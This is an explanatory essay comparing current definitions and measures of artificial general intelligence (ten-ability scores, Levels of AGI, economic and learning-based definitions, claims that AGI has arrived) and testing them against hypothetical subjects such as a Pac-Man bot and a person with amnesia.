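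Failing to meet such a definition also does not reduce anyone's moral standing, meaning the degree to which their interests matter for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about the basis of that standing. Some emphasise the capacity to suffer, and Kittay emphasises people's relationships with those who care for them. Peter Singer, whose work she criticises, also gives weight to self-awareness and the ability to think about one's future. Measuring how many tasks someone can do does not show which view is right. For the same reason, a machine would not acquire rights just by meeting a definition of AGI, and anyone who thinks it deserves them would need a separate argument.

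## Current definitions of AGI applied to the same subjects

In September 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Other definitions are specific enough to check, at least in part. Most compare a machine with people by its results on tests of separate mental abilities, its rank among people on a wide range of tasks, or the amount of paid work it can do.

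### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores machines on ten broad abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. A system that is perfect at mathematics but can do nothing else scores 10%.

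| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
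| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a picture of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
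| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The scores are out of date. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, and nobody seems to have published a score for a newer one.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. For example, a user can make up for a model's inability to remember last week's project by pasting the whole project into its context. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

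*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that when the total score is an ordinary average, a high score for one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

A geometric mean, which the AI GameStore used to combine its game scores, would reveal the gap by giving GPT-5 an overall score of zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. But Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, would presumably also get zero, so this formula is too strict for a definition that people with general intelligence should be able to meet.

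### Krakauer's criticism

In psychology, "general intelligence" usually refers to the correlations between people's abilities, not to how many abilities a person has. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks whether language models show general intelligence in this sense. He treats 39 models from 2019 to 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as their tests.

His main tool was the *first principal component*, the single weighted total of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test takers. On sets of human tests, it typically captures 40–60% of the variation. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, it captured 90%. Part of that share came from newer models being better at everything, but it was still 77% after he removed the effect of release dates.

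If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the share for *k* tests is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With four tests and a correlation of 0.90, this gives a share of (1 + 3 × 0.90) ÷ 4, or about 92%. Krakauer found that share on four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It then fell to 80%, and to 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. He concludes that AI is branching out into a more varied set of abilities rather than moving toward a single general ability.

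The evidence for the fall is weak. The 64% comes from only four models, and Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional. When he analyzed new and old models together instead of studying each period separately, the share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

Even a real fall in the correlations would not show that models were becoming less general in the sense that matters for AGI. Correlations depend on the differences between models, not on how good the models are. If every model answered every question correctly, their scores would be identical and there would be no correlation to calculate.

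Krakauer's work is more useful as a warning about applying human tests to AI models. If abilities are less correlated in newer models, high scores on ten abilities predict an eleventh less well than they would for a person.

### Levels of performance and generality

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Above level 0, which means no AI, there are five levels of performance:

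| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Morris and colleagues could therefore rate Deep Blue as a virtuoso at chess and still place ChatGPT, which was much weaker at any one task, on the lowest level of AGI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports that the second level, "competent AGI", is closest to what most people mean by AGI. It requires a system to perform as well as a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Under this scheme, physical abilities make a system more general but are not required.

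Two degrees of breadth are too few, because a program that plays one Atari game and one that plays all 57 both count as "narrow". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how different they are.

Google DeepMind published a more detailed scheme in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A tester would then do the following:

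1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, varied in format and checked by an outside party.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, and show the ten results as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues say a system that lags behind people on any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But if "people" means the median of the sample, most people would not meet this standard either, because they fall below the median on at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not set a particular profile as the threshold for AGI, which avoids excluding most of humanity but leaves the threshold undefined.

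Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because users never interact with the model by itself. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, and that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can use the internet.

Nobody can yet apply the scheme fully. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the three profiles they present are of hypothetical systems.

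### The ability to do paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires breadth, better performance than people and little supervision, but it does not specify how a system thinks or learns.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures part of this. Agents attempt real freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

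That is a rise of more than sixteenfold in about a year, but 41.3% does not mean that the model can do 41.3% of jobs. The index covers only remote work, so it leaves out jobs such as nursing and plumbing. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, while many employees have to work out what needs doing. On the other hand, an agent that fails most projects could still save a company a lot of labour if its work is quick to check.

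Astra's results on other tests were similarly uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions of AGI because a product can earn billions of dollars, as the iPhone has, without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

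A definition of AGI based on economically valuable work easily excludes the iPhone, which does not do most people's jobs. Farm machinery is harder to exclude. When most people worked on farms, a fleet of tractors and harvesters could have done a large share of the economically valuable work without being able to do anything else. Modern economies are more varied, so a system that could do most of today's work would almost certainly be general, but that follows from the current economy rather than from what intelligence is.

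### Five subjects and five definitions

The same five subjects can show where these definitions disagree, together with universal intelligence and skill-acquisition efficiency:

- a bot that plays Pac-Man by hand-written rules
- an Atari learner like EfficientZero, which can learn many games, one at a time
- a leading language-model agent of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, with its usual memory software
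- a mathematician who can see and hear but can't speak or use his hands
- a person with dense amnesia, like Henry Molaison

Two of the definitions have no agreed pass mark, so this section sets one for each. A subject passes Legg and Hutter's definition if its universal intelligence score is at least as high as a typical adult's. It passes on skill-acquisition efficiency if it can learn any mental skill that people can learn, with about as little practice as they need. The section judges "Competent AGI" on the kinds of mental tasks that most adults do.

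| | Ten abilities (100%) | Competent AGI | Most paid work | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man bot | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Atari learner | Fails | Fails | Fails | Undetermined | Fails |
| Language-model agent | Undetermined | Undetermined | Fails | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Paralysed mathematician | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
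| Person with amnesia | Fails | Undetermined | Fails | Undetermined | Fails |

The mathematician's failure on the ten abilities is surprising, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they excluded six physical or sensory abilities that are part of the underlying theory. But some of the remaining tests need a voice or hands. Without adjustments, the mathematician would lose 1 point for writing speed, 2 for reaction times, 1 for moving a pointer, 3 for natural speech and 3 for producing images, leaving a score of at most 90%.

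Molaison would also get at most 90%, because he would lose nearly all of the 10 points for storing new memories. The two men could have the same total even though the mathematician could work on a proof for years and Molaison would forget that he had started one. This is a good reason to publish all ten scores. An examiner could restore most of the mathematician's points by giving him other ways to answer, but this would not restore any of Molaison's.

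Some measures are harder on physical impairment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to the senses and movement:

generality = 0.5 × average mental score + 0.5 × sensory and motor score

Each ability gets 0, 0.5 or 1. If the mathematician gets 1 for every mental ability and 0.5 for the senses and movement, his generality is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Someone who gets 0.5 for every mental ability and 1 for the senses and movement would also get 0.75.

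Every subject in the table fails the economic definition. Even the two people fail, because no individual can outperform other people at most kinds of work, so the definition describes something closer to a workforce than to a person.

The Atari learner might do well on universal intelligence because the measure gives simple environments most of the weight. A program that learns which button brings a reward might do as well as a person in many of them. The same weighting helps the person with amnesia, who could rediscover a very simple rule within seconds each time he forgot it. He does worse on skill-acquisition efficiency because many skills take days of practice and depend on remembering what worked.

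The language-model agent has the most undetermined results. Nobody has published its score on the ten abilities or compared it with skilled adults on a representative list of cognitive tasks, although it would probably do well on the tasks with clear answers. Its result for skill-acquisition efficiency depends on whether its training counts as experience. Its clearest result is that it fails at paid work, but this is also the result most likely to change soon.

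### The argument that AGI already exists

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* comment that cited Hawking, argued months before GPT-6 Astra that AGI was already here. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and do them well.
2. Individual people have general intelligence, although they make mistakes and can't do everything. So perfection and universal mastery are not required.
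3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do and say, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles it, but evidence accumulates.
4. Language models hold adequate conversations, win gold medals at olympiads and solve problems at the level of a PhD in several fields. This is more than we demand of most people.
5. So language models have general intelligence.

Johnson describes a further tier of evidence, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which Chen and colleagues do not require because very few people could provide them.

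The conclusion depends heavily on "almost all" in the first step. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd found models from early 2026 superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all humans at others, and called them impressively general but not AGI. Chen and colleagues can reply that people have gaps too, but then they need to explain how many gaps are too many. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, adds that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Someone could agree that a model has a fair amount of general intelligence and still use "AGI" for something more demanding.

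In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term "AGI". They have a point about its history. Burnell and colleagues quote the 2007 book that popularised the term, in which Goertzel and Pennachin required autonomous self-control and the ability to learn to solve problems new to the system. An old definition is not binding, but this one shows that critics did not invent the requirements of autonomy and learning after the models improved.

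Chen and colleagues address autonomy by comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would count as intelligent if it answered accurately whenever someone consulted it. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly.

Autonomy can mean choosing one's own goals or carrying out a long task without help, and the two are easy to confuse. The oracle is a good argument against requiring self-chosen goals, since an accountant who only works on what clients bring in is still intelligent. But it is a poor argument against requiring independent work, because much of what people do with their intelligence, such as running a project, can't be reduced to answering questions. An agent that stops whenever something unexpected happens lacks an ability that most adults have. Agents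 have improved a lot at working independently since February, and anyone can test this ability without deciding whether agents have goals of their own.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes independent action but leaves unclear whether good answers to a tester's prompts are enough to qualify a system as AGI.

Unreliability is a stronger objection. Chen and colleagues argue that false statements by models don't rule out general intelligence, because people also confidently state false memories. Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer with an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers even when the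 material described the facts as uncertain.

This difference matters because someone who knows when they may be wrong can ask for help. Of two judges with the same number of correct answers, one can therefore be much more useful to work with. The difference doesn't show that the models lack intelligence altogether, and newer models may behave differently.

Reliability was still a problem for GPT-6 Astra. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), it could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. If Astra had failed at a steady hourly rate, it would have reached 80% on tasks of about 3.9 hours, because 0.5^(3.9 ÷ 12) is about 0.8. The real figure is much shorter, so Astra must also have failed a fair number of short tasks for reasons other than their length.

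The disagreement about learning concerns what intelligence is. Language models need far more text to learn a language than a child hears. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if the two had to take up a different game every year, the slow learner would never become good at any of them. Learning speed therefore matters much more when the tasks keep changing, which is the case Chollet's definition is designed for, than when they are fixed.

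Since the comment appeared, models have learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, so the objection that they can't learn anything from a few examples no longer holds. A stronger objection is that they don't keep what they learn. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says of Astra's run on those games that "the learning dies with the run". Forrester still calls Astra AGI, because its definition includes a first stage for systems that work under close supervision and learn within a single task.

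Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI proofs as rapid recombination of known techniques, applied to isolated problems that were sometimes merely obscure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis later in 2026 weakened this argument, since that problem is not obscure. But it is still a proof in one field, so it is stronger evidence against their low opinion of the models' mathematics than it is evidence that the models are general.

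### Legg's Minimal AGI and Hassabis's relativity test

Shane Legg deals with the disagreement about the threshold for AGI by setting more than one threshold. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. "Full AGI" could also do what exceptional people achieve, such as developing a new theory in physics. A system that proves famous theorems but can't learn a new office routine could have some of the abilities required for full AGI and still not qualify as minimal AGI.

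*How Far Are We From AGI* notes that in 2009 Legg predicted a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. Because he was still giving odds, he evidently did not think Brockman and Huang had settled whether AGI had already been achieved.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "AGI" only for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

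The cut-off helps deal with memorisation. A modern model has been trained on thousands of explanations of general relativity, so deriving the theory proves little. A model trained without them would have to derive the theory itself, and physicists could recognise the right answer, which is difficult to do with a new discovery.

The test would still be hard to run fairly. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects and predicted that gravity bends light, so moving the cut-off by a few months could change how much was left to discover. There is also far less text from before 1911 than from today, so a model could fail because it had too little to learn from. The testers also know the answer, so they could keep adjusting the training or the prompts until the model produced it, without realising how much they had helped.

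Passing the test would be strong evidence of scientific originality. But almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find the theory, so the test suits a definition of AGI that includes the highest human achievements, not Minimal AGI.

### Definitions and values

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that disagreements about AGI are partly disagreements about values. They say that definitions rest on incompatible ideas about what matters, and that people often present these choices as purely technical. They conclude that no single definition is correct, and they want a wider range of people to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

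The definitions in the table differ in what they count and how much weight they give it. No experiment could show that one of these choices is right, because they depend on what the definition is for. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and hearing the same weight, and concede that other weights would be reasonable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so it counts the work of a paid nanny but probably not the same work by a parent. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so a pair of buttons counts for more than a hospital.

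Choosing a definition of AGI involves judgement, but some definitions are still better than others. A poverty line also involves a judgement about what people need, but once a government has chosen one, the number of people below it is a matter of fact. A definition can also be poorly suited to its purpose. For example, a score that gives 10% to hearing and nothing to working unsupervised is a poor choice for forecasting unemployment among office workers, whatever its merits in psychology.

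Value judgements do more harm when people make them after seeing the results. A company can then choose a definition that its new model meets, and a critic can choose one that the model fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the ten-ability definition offers some protection against this, because psychologists had already fixed the list of abilities and nobody can drop the ones a model does poorly on without announcing a revision. Forrester likewise published its criteria in August 2025, more than a year before it applied them to Astra. Someone who rejects Forrester's low threshold can still check whether Astra met it, whereas Huang's announcement did not allow such a check.
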